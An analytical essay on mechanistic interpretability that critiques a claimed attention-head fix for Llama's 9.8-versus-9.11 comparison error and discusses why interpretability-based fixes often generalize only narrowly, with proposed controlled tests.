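*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that turning these neurons down reduced the error rate by 21 percent. It doesn't specify which number pairs Transluce tested, or whether the reduction is in percentage points or relative to the original rate. If half the answers were wrong at first, the error rate would have fallen to 29 percent in the first case and about 40 percent in the second, so many errors would remain either way.

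Sandoval also used Monitor's code to find neurons that respond to "9.11", and compared their activations on a prompt the model answers correctly and one it gets wrong. The most active neuron had an activation of 1.68 on the correctly answered prompt and 1.80 on the other. Such neurons may push the model towards 9.11, but they are active on both prompts, so they don't easily explain why only one fails.

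### Attention heads in layer 10

Sandoval's own explanation concerns the prompt's format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was always wrong when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it (the Q&A format). It was always right when the question was followed by "Answer:" (the simple format). The fix copies the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a run in the simple format into a run in the Q&A format. This corrected the answer in 1,000 of 1,000 trials, and copying in the other direction caused the error. The same fix failed at layers 9 and 11.

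According to the paper, any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads are enough for the repair, seven are too few, and the odd-numbered heads never work. Sandoval concludes that the even heads compare numbers and the odd heads have other functions.

It would be very strange if only the even-numbered heads could repair the error, because head numbering is largely arbitrary. If 16 of the 32 heads could repair it and every set of 16 were equally likely, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones would be 1 in 601 million. A pattern this regular may come from the code that selects the heads. Renumbering the heads without changing what the model computes would test this.

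The paper also contradicts itself about what worked:

- The introduction states that the repair needs all 32 heads, but later sections state that eight are enough.
- One figure shows every even head succeeding alone, while a table gives single heads a success rate of zero.
- The main text describes copying what the heads output, but the appendix describes copying their attention weights, which determine where they look.
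- An appendix lists the Q&A prompt as the one the model answers correctly.

The number of tests is also implausible. Trying every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each, would take about 6.6 million runs. The paper reports a total computing time of four to five hours, running one prompt at a time. Finishing all the runs in that time would require more than 360 answers per second, so Sandoval probably tested only some of the combinations.

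At layer 25, the token "9" was much more probable in the simple format than in the Q&A format. The paper interprets this as the model having committed to 9.8 by that layer, but 9.11 also begins with "9", so the difference can't show which answer the model was about to give.

### One question asked 1,000 times

The 1,000 trials all used the same question, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, so they amount to one successful repair.

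Some of the reported results don't fit this setup. The paper gives a 95 percent error rate for the model's official chat format, but identical runs should all be right or all be wrong. It also reports error rates such as 85 and 95 percent for other models run ten times each on the same prompt, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10 percent.

Sandoval tested five number pairs in all:

| Pair | Simple format | Q&A format | Success of the fix |
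|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | 100% |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Nothing to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Nothing to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Nothing to repair |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | 0% |

The text reports that the fix works whenever the bug appears and gives a figure of "80% of tested pairs". An appendix counts four of the five pairs as successes, which seems to include the three pairs that had no error. The bug appeared in two pairs and the fix repaired one of them, so the 95 percent interval for its success rate is 9 to 91 percent.

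The failure on 10.9 and 10.11 isn't strong evidence against the explanation either, because the model's answer in the simple format was unclear, so there was no clearly correct run to copy from.

NYU Tandon announced in *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads* that the fix improved accuracy by 60 percent and did not affect overall performance. In the paper, however, 60 percent is the share of the attention pattern that the patch has to replace before it works. The paper reports no test of overall performance.

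### What the copied output may contain

The fix copies output from a run that already gives the right answer, so it could work in at least three ways. The copied output might contain the answer, 9.8, or it might contain "the first number", since 9.8 comes first in the question. Or it might make the model process the Q&A prompt the way it processes the simple one. Only the third would support the claim that the format disrupts the comparison.

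In another model, patches have transferred which of two positions held the answer. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two whole numbers. When the researchers copied activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The patch had transferred the fact that the first number was larger, not the value 60. They designed the test so that a patch couldn't succeed by reinserting the answer from the earlier run, and they used numbers with different first digits so that the first token would identify the answer.

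Layer 10 may be too early for the copied output to contain a finished answer. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) traced comparisons of four-digit whole numbers in the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Along the two main directions of variation in the model's internal states, "yes" and "no" cases first separated at around layer 13. If decimals work similarly, the patch probably changes something that happens before the comparison, such as how the model processes the prompt.

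The same experiment counts against the idea that even-numbered heads in layer 10 compare the numbers. None of the ten heads with the largest effects was in layer 10, and five of the ten were odd-numbered. Bhardia and colleagues think the computation is spread over many heads in this model. However, they didn't test decimals or different prompt formats.

The patch also misaligns the two prompts. It copies activations position by position, but the "Q:" at the start of one prompt shifts every later word, so the output recorded at one word is inserted at a different word. This disturbance might itself cause the repair, which a sham edit would help to test. Sandoval reports a random control for a separate experiment on neurons, but not for this patch.

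### Numbers stored digit by digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with a pattern in models' arithmetic errors. When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, its wrong answers usually differ from the right one by a multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had misread one digit. When it compares two numbers that differ in only one digit, its error rate is 6 percent if they differ in the units digit, 3 percent for tens and 8 percent for hundreds. A model that stored each number as a single quantity should make the most errors on numbers that differ only in units, because they are closest.

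They trained probes that represent each digit t as a point on a circle:

(cos(2πt ÷ 10), sin(2πt ÷ 10))

Probing each digit separately recovered the whole number in 91 percent of cases in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. A probe that used one circle for the number's whole value succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses these digits by moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle. This should change the digit by 5, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model's output changed exactly as intended in 10 to 15 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent expected from substituting a random number. The digits affect the output, but the model may also store numbers in other ways.

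Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, later used probes built from waves of many frequencies and could usually read a number's full value with over 90 percent accuracy. The earlier failure to read the value was therefore partly a limitation of the probe.

Sandoval cites digit-wise storage as a possible cause of the 9.11 error, but Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers. Storing digits separately also doesn't by itself predict the error, because a model that compared the digits after the decimal point from left to right would compare 8 with 1 and answer correctly.

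To explain the error, we also have to assume something about how the model lines up the digits. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so the digits after the decimal points are the tokens "8" and "11". If the model lines them up as whole numbers, 11 has a 1 in the tens place and 8 has nothing there, so 11 is larger. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes the error to tokenization.

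Some models' written explanations follow this kind of reasoning. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. But Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, so the error doesn't require a combined token for 11. Written explanations are also an unreliable guide to what happens inside a model. In the Opper poll, GPT-3.5 Turbo compared 11 with 9, while Llama 3.3 70B cited the digits in the hundredths place for the same wrong answer.

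Sandoval's five pairs are a more serious problem for this explanation. A model that read the digits after the point as whole numbers should get all five wrong, but Llama got three of them right in both formats. In those three pairs, the smaller decimal has the larger whole number after the point (12 against 7, 85 against 9, and 25 against 4).

The model got two of the five pairs wrong, and both contain ".11". The errors might come from something specific to that number, such as its association with September 11. However, two errors distributed at random among five pairs would fall on these two 10 percent of the time.

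### When the comparison is right but the answer is wrong

The model may also compare the numbers correctly and then fail to use the result. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 55 percent correctly, but a simple probe could read the right answer from its internal states 95 percent of the time. This shows that the internal states contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't require knowing why the model failed, raised its accuracy to 96 percent.

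Yuchi and colleagues also found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. The wrong answer comes second in "9.8 or 9.11", so this preference could produce the error. That preference can't fully explain the errors of Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly chose 8.7 over 8.12 in Sandoval's test. In the Opper poll, the model chose 9.11 even though it was the first option.

In Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT, the error seems to come from a bias towards "yes". Singhvi (2025), in *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, asked whether one number was greater than another and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. The table gives accuracy in percent:

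| Kind of pair | Correct answer is yes | Correct answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals of different lengths | 100 | 15 |
| Decimals of the same length | 100 | 5 |
| Whole numbers of different lengths | 99 | 71 |
| Whole numbers of the same length | 99 | 74 |

This model would usually agree that 9.11 is greater than 9.8, but it would also agree that 9.8 is greater than 9.11. Reading the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers can't explain this, because that mistake gives the right answer when both numbers have the same number of decimal places.

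Singhvi found that the signal for the correct answer was clearer shortly before the last layer than after it. Switching off 50 of the 9,216 neurons in the last layer's MLP raised accuracy, including on examples that Singhvi had not used to choose those neurons. Singhvi spent about 15 hours on the project but tested far more number pairs than Sandoval did. The results suggest that different models can make the same mistake for unrelated reasons.

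### Which explanations can be true together

For Llama, the explanations based on digits and on Bible verses fit together well. Reading 9.11 as a verse means treating the 11 as a whole number. Storing numbers by their digits could make this reading possible, associations with verses or dates could make it more likely for certain numbers, and the prompt's format could affect how much the reading influences the answer.

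Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found a similar mixture in comparisons such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models' answers fitted a combination of rough cues about the numbers and units better than exact conversion to a common scale, and accuracy fell when the two quantities were close. If Llama compares 9.8 and 9.11 in this way, changing any of several cues could change a close decision, and each cue whose change fixed the error would appear to be its cause.

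Some of the stronger claims conflict. If the model uses the even heads in layer 10 to compare numbers in general, tracing comparisons of whole numbers should also have identified those heads, but it didn't. If reading the digits after the point as whole numbers is enough to cause the error, Llama should also get the comparison of 8.7 and 8.12 wrong.

### A test that would separate them

A better test would use a few hundred number pairs of each kind, chosen before anyone looks at the model's answers, and count each pair as one case. These examples show how three possible causes make different predictions:

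| Question: which is bigger? | Reads them as verses or dates | Reads the digits after the point as whole numbers | Prefers the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 or 9.11 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9.11 or 9.8 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 157.8 or 157.63 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9.23 or 9.11 | Right | Right | Wrong |

Comparing 9.8 and 9.11 can't distinguish any of the three causes from the others. The third row is the most useful for separating the first two, because no book of the Bible has 157 chapters and no date looks like 157.63, but 63 is still greater than 8.

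Sandoval's explanation predicts that the format matters, but not which numbers will cause errors. The researcher should therefore ask every question in both formats. If the format is the main cause, the model should get many different pairs of numbers wrong in the Q&A format and right in the simple one.

The context should vary too. If the model treats the numbers as verses or dates, asking about 9.8 and 9.11 metres should reduce the errors. Questions about versions can reveal the opposite mistake. When Liang asked whether version 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the numbers as decimals and answered 9.9.

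The researcher would then try each repair on the same pairs. If the verse explanation is right, turning down the verse neurons should correct the model's answers on pairs that resemble verses but have little effect on 157.8 and 157.63. It should also make the model worse at judging which of two verses comes later. Turning down the same number of randomly chosen neurons should cause neither change.

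The digit-based explanation suggests a different repair. A researcher could replace the model's early internal state at "8" in 9.8 with its state at "80" in 9.80. The 8 would then be in the tens place, which should correct the comparison of 157.8 with 157.63 as well as that of 9.8 with 9.11.

The layer-10 patch needs a source run with different numbers and the larger one in second place. "Which is bigger: 7.85 or 7.9?" would work, because Sandoval reports that Llama answers this pair correctly in both formats. The researcher would match the two prompts word by word and copy the layer's attention output from the simple format into the failing question about 9.8 and 9.11. There are three informative outcomes:

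- If the model still answers 9.11, the patch may have transferred the position of the larger number, or simply had no effect. Putting 9.11 first in the failing question would separate these, because a patch that transfers "the second number" should then produce 9.8.
- If it answers 7.9, the patch transferred the old answer.
- If it answers 9.8, the patch changed how the model handles the new question.

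In the last case, the researcher should repeat the patch with 7.85 and 7.9 in the Q&A format. If that works equally well, the original patch didn't work by supplying the simple format.

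## What does a fix that works only narrowly reveal?

A narrow fix repairs the cases it was built from and few or no others. Fixes are often narrow to some degree. Copying attention output between prompts corrected the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 but not that of 10.9 and 10.11. *RESCUE* switched off rows in Qwen, and this repaired far fewer problems after they were reworded. A fix may be narrow because the explanation behind it is false, but there are at least four other possible reasons.

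Suppose that halving the famous-city head corrects the capitals of Australia and a few other countries, but not most. There are five ways to read this:

1. **The explanation is false, and the researcher fitted the fix to its examples.** The head has nothing to do with the error, and halving it happened to tip a few close decisions.
2. **The explanation is true of one of several routes to the same error.** This head promotes the best-known city on some questions, and a different head does so on others.
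3. **The explanation describes a late symptom.** An earlier layer has already settled on the best-known city, and the head is one of several components that pass this on.
4. **The explanation is true, but the intervention failed.** The researcher changed the head too little or at the wrong token, or other components compensated.
5. **The errors only look alike.** The model may name Almaty as the capital of Kazakhstan because it learned from text written before 1997, when Almaty was the capital.

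A fix may work only narrowly because the explanation behind it was overfitted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) warns that a cause may exist only on the narrow inputs used to find it, and that more powerful search methods are more likely to overfit in this way. The same error may also have several causes. In the errors with closing parentheses, Rai and colleagues found many components that each made their own prediction, so different faulty components could produce the same wrong token.

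### Checking the component where the fix failed

To tell these readings apart, the researcher can check whether the blamed component misbehaves in the cases that the fix did not repair. The researcher first has to define "misbehaves". For the famous-city head, it could mean "adds at least 3 to the wrong city's score on a question about a capital". The researcher measures this in the unmodified model, because the fix changes the head's output.

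These invented cases show the four possible combinations:

| Capital of | Head adds to wrong city | Scores before | Scores after halving | Head misbehaves? | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 5 | Istanbul 6, Ankara 5 | Istanbul 3.5, Ankara 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | 5 | Rio de Janeiro 9, Brasília 5 | Rio de Janeiro 6.5, Brasília 5 | Yes | No |
| Switzerland | 0.4 | Zurich 5.1, Bern 5 | Zurich 4.9, Bern 5 | No | Yes |
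| Kazakhstan | 0.4 | Almaty 7, Astana 5 | Almaty 6.8, Astana 5 | No | No |

Turkey is what the explanation predicts, and cases like it support the explanation.

In Brazil's case, the head does what the explanation says, but halving its output isn't enough. The fix may be too weak, other components may be compensating, or the head may be passing on an earlier error. Switching the head off completely would lower Rio de Janeiro's score to 4 and correct the answer, so the fix was too weak. If that had failed too, the researcher would investigate the other two possibilities.

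The model's answer for Switzerland changed even though the head contributed little to the error. The model had the two cities almost tied, so nearly any change could have reversed their order. Repairs like this one shouldn't count as evidence for the explanation.

The explanation doesn't cover Kazakhstan at all. The researcher would look for what does raise Almaty's score. If it is another head that also promotes the best-known cities of other countries, the model has two mechanisms that produce the same error. If it is an outdated fact about Kazakhstan, the Kazakhstan error is a different bug.

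The check also needs questions that the model answers correctly. If the head misbehaves about as often on those as on the failures, and the fix works no better where the head misbehaves than elsewhere, the explanation is probably false.

The overall repair rate hides these differences. Suppose the same fix repairs 12 of 40 failures in each of two models:

| | Misbehaves, repaired | Misbehaves, not repaired | Behaves, repaired | Behaves, not repaired |
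|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 11 | 4 | 1 | 24 |
| Model B | 11 | 24 | 1 | 4 |

In model A, the head misbehaves in 15 of the 40 failures. The fix repairs 11 of those and 1 of the other 25. The explanation seems right about a minority of the errors, so the researcher should look for another cause of the rest. In model B, the head misbehaves in 35 of the 40 failures, but the fix repairs only 11 of those. The researcher should try a better intervention or look for an earlier cause.

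In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort inputs in a related way, but use only those the model answers correctly. They trained GPT-2 small to classify statements of the form "(A and B) or C" as true or false. One candidate explanation was that a particular location in layer 7 held the final answer. When they swapped activations there between pairs of inputs, the output changed as predicted about 78 percent of the time.

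They then grouped the inputs by which swaps had worked. In the group where the explanation held, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the answer depended only on C. A location that tracked only C would pass the test on those inputs and fail it on others. The pattern of failures showed what the explanation was missing, which the 78 percent score did not.

### Wrong answers with different causes

Factual errors can look alike but have different causes. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models each trivia question six times. They counted an answer as known if all six replies were right and as unknown if none were. When they then changed the prompts, for example by adding an instruction to be truthful, the models got 3 to 14 percent of the known answers wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after such an instruction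 it said "Arctic fox".

Simhi and colleagues steered 48 attention heads away from their average output on wrong answers and towards their average output on right ones. On one of the two question sets, this corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors where the model knew the answer, but only 5 to 7 percent of those where it didn't. They calculated a separate steering direction for each kind of error, so the difference doesn't come from applying a fix built for one kind to the other. Pooling the two kinds would have produced a single low repair rate for two different problems.

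A simpler explanation may account for part of the difference, since an error that appears only under some prompts is probably a close decision that many changes could reverse. Still, prompting shows a similar pattern. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) found that simple prompts helped much more when the model had the knowledge. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), errors are hardest to correct when the model lacks accessible knowledge, even if it receives outside information.

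### A fix that follows the answer's letter

Steering can appear to change a model's judgment when it mainly changes which letter the model picks. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given setting. They built steering vectors to move the models from one judgment to another, such as from "taboo" to "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors.

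When the answer letters were reassigned, the steering effect mostly followed the old letters. A vector that changed the judgment should still have favoured "expected", whatever its letter. With the original letters, steering moved the relative scores of the two answers by 4.63 in the intended direction. After one reassignment, it moved them by 3.00 towards the old letter and by 0.33 away from the intended meaning. The effect appeared mainly in later layers, and a part of the vector with 15.4 percent of its squared length retained 96.3 percent of the effect.

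A bug fix like this could pass every test that kept the original letters and fail as soon as they changed. Steering doesn't always have this problem. On another dataset, about whether actions were good or bad, it mostly followed the meaning. Changing the letters is an easy way to check whether a fix depends on the letters or the meaning.

### When other components compensate

A fix can also fail because other components compensate for the one it changes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair in several models, though the amount varied between attention heads.

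In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup heads compensate when other attention heads are switched off in GPT-2 small. They used sentences in which John gives something to Mary, where three heads help the model produce "Mary". Switching off all three reduced Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

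One way to find backup heads is to measure the effect of switching off each head twice, once with the main heads working and once without them. The heads whose effect grows most are the likely backups. This growth distinguished the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, while the best measure calculated from the intact model scored 0.67. The evidence from other models is weaker. In eight of them, the selected heads filled gaps in a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the next-ranked heads of the same type in only five of the eight.

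A researcher could test a fix in the same way. After turning down the famous-city head, they could look for heads that now contribute more to the answer "Rio de Janeiro", hold them at their earlier values, and see whether the model answers "Brasília". If it does, the explanation was right about the famous-city head but left out its backups. However, the existing experiments study behaviour that the model gets right, so they don't show how often a faulty component has backups.

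Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when the main component fails. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons carry just over half of the effect. Many other components work against those neurons all the time, and this opposition shrinks when the neurons' signal does. Ahmad and colleagues describe each such component with a straight line:

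contribution = fixed amount + slope × strength of the main signal

The signal's strength is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the components' contributions at other strengths fairly well. But the researchers studied only one task, and they chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

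A correct fix can be too weak if another component counteracts the one being fixed. Suppose that for every point the famous-city head adds to the wrong city's score, another component subtracts 0.4. Halving the head's contribution from 5 points to 2.5 also halves the subtraction from 2 points to 1, so the score falls by only 1.5. A wrong answer that led by 2 points would still win. If the compensation is this regular, a researcher can measure it with small changes and calculate how strong the fix must be. But small changes won't reveal backups that start working only when the main component fails.

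Compensation can still be a problem when a component is weakened instead of turned off. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found it in Pythia-410M when the researchers stored some heads' weights at very low precision, which damaged the heads but left them active.

### Simplified accounts that fail on new data

An explanation may identify the right component but simplify what it does. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the model by keeping only four dimensions of the vectors that determine where the second layer attends. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified model often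 disagreed with it.

A different simplification had the opposite fault. When each position attended only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested deeper than in training, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the original's performance on those brackets.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in small models trained on Java code. Simplifying the attention heads changed more of the models' predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. A fix based on a simplified account could target the right component and still fail in the same way, because the account describes that component incorrectly.

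More recent work suggests that models may also use different components for different wordings. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences on which GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. In one case, a patch based on another sentence's circuit encouraged singular verbs when it should have encouraged plural ones. Models trained to have mostly zero weights also used different circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. If so, we should expect even true explanations to produce narrow fixes.

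Other circuits have generalized better. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also studied verb agreement and found a circuit that carried over to new subjects, new verbs and most rewordings, but not to sentences with an adverb just before the verb. The circuits in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* also carried over to reworded instructions. Renaming the labels in the prompt as well changed the circuits more, leaving an overlap of 39 to 56 percent in one comparison.

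Some of the disagreement may come from the tracing methods. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that a circuit traced on a question can fail to reproduce the model's performance on that question, even when a circuit traced on a paraphrase reproduces it. Finding two different circuits therefore doesn't prove that the model works in two different ways. Checking one named component on every failure avoids this problem because it doesn't require tracing a new circuit each time.

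### Three kinds of failure in "Fragile Reasoning"

*Fragile Reasoning* uses low repair rates to support a theory about where errors come from. Han and colleagues ran their layer-by-layer patching test on 60 failures from each of three models, all on mathematics problems with changed names or number formats. They also switched off each layer's attention or MLP output in turn on the same failures.

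They then sorted the failures into three classes:

- **Localized:** patching corrects more than 50 percent of failures.
- **Distributed:** patching corrects fewer than 10 percent, and switching off attention corrects more than switching off MLPs.
- **Entangled:** patching corrects fewer than 10 percent, and switching off MLPs corrects more than switching off attention.

Each class contains exactly one model. The middle columns show how many layers, on average, corrected a failure when switched off.

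| Model | Corrected by patching, of 60 | Attention layers | MLP layers | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 | 5.78 | 4.95 | Localized |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 1.13 | 0.78 | Distributed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1.75 | 2.15 | Entangled |

Han and colleagues predicted that localized failures would be easiest to repair. They tried steering with an average correction and fine-tuning a few layers chosen using the diagnosis. On Qwen, they also tried ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix, altering its response to a single direction in the input.

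| Model | Steering | Fine-tuning chosen layers | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27 of 222 (12.2%) | 25 of 222 (11.3%) | Not reported |
| Mistral-7B | 16 of 305 (5.2%) | 15 of 305 (4.9%) | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | −2 of 180 (−1.1%) |

The models came out in the predicted order, but this is weak support for the three classes. Steering's advantage was larger on Llama than on the other two models. The difference from Mistral is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.004), but the difference from Qwen could be (p ≈ 0.09). With one model per class, any other difference between the models could also explain the result. Even if the classes were meaningless, Llama would have had a one in three chance of coming first.

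The low correction rate for Llama is a bigger problem. The paper proposes that Llama's failures pass through a narrow pathway, so a repair there should correct most of them, but both methods left about 88 percent uncorrected. Patching corrected many more, but it used activations specific to each problem, so it shows that the errors can be reversed without showing that they share a location.

The ablation results suggest that the supposedly localized failures in Llama may instead have been close decisions that many disturbances could reverse. These failures had the most places where they could be corrected. On average, Han and colleagues could correct one by switching off any one of nearly six attention layers or five MLP layers. In Qwen, switching off an MLP layer corrected 29 of 60 failures, while supplying activations from the correct run corrected none. It would be strange if deleting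 a layer's output did more to restore the right computation than supplying the right values. Sham edits would help test this interpretation, but the paper describes no random controls.

A few different results would also have swapped the distributed and entangled classifications. Switching off attention corrected 27 of Mistral's failures and switching off MLPs corrected 21, while the numbers for Qwen were 24 and 29.

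ROME's negative score is hard to interpret. The paper defines recovery as the number of wrong answers that became right, which can't be negative, so the score for ROME must also subtract answers that got worse. Most of the edited outputs were malformed, which suggests that the edit damaged the model. The result doesn't show that entangled failures in particular resist such edits, especially without a comparison on Llama. The paper also doesn't state whether the 100 samples used to build the steering vectors were separate from the failures used to test them.

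The failures may be a mixture of different bugs. Fine-tuning layers 3 to 5 of Llama repaired 18.2 percent of the errors caused by changed names but 7.6 percent of those caused by changed number formats. Steering, however, repaired the two kinds of error at similar rates (13.0 and 11.7 percent).

A better test would compare the 197 Llama failures that remained after fine-tuning with the 25 that were repaired. If rewording disturbed layers 3 to 5 as much in both groups, the location may be right and the fix too crude. If it disturbed them much less in the remaining failures, most of the failures probably start elsewhere.

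### Fixes that help too much

A fix can also work too broadly, repairing errors it shouldn't affect if the explanation is right. If halving the famous-city head also improved the model's arithmetic, the explanation would be wrong in some way, because a head that only promotes cities has no role in arithmetic. The fix might be acting through a general effect, such as making the model less confident or its answers longer.

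Some general effects raise scores without improving the model's reasoning. For example, a fix might lead the model to write its answer in a form the scoring program can read. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tracked such changes on 256 problems. Steering affected answer length and whether a program could parse the answers, but the effects varied between methods and showed no common pattern of better reasoning.

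Random changes can also have large effects. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In several conditions, the chosen vector changed the score no more clearly than 20 random vectors of the same size. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The chosen direction had a much larger effect, moving the behaviour 18 to 34 points relative to the random one.

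Disrupting a model doesn't always change the target behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering directions with several controls at 109 settings. The chosen directions changed the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, and random directions of the same size changed it by 0.001. It also tested random directions that disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the chosen ones did, and these had almost no effect on the target behaviour either. Matching disruption is a stricter control than matching size, because two changes of equal size can disrupt a model by very different amounts.

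If sham edits matched in this way also improve arithmetic, the improvement is not evidence about the famous-city head. If only the real fix improves it, the head probably does more than the explanation covers. It might promote the most familiar answer, whether a city or a number. The researcher could then test this broader explanation on new questions, such as ones where a famous inventor is the wrong answer.
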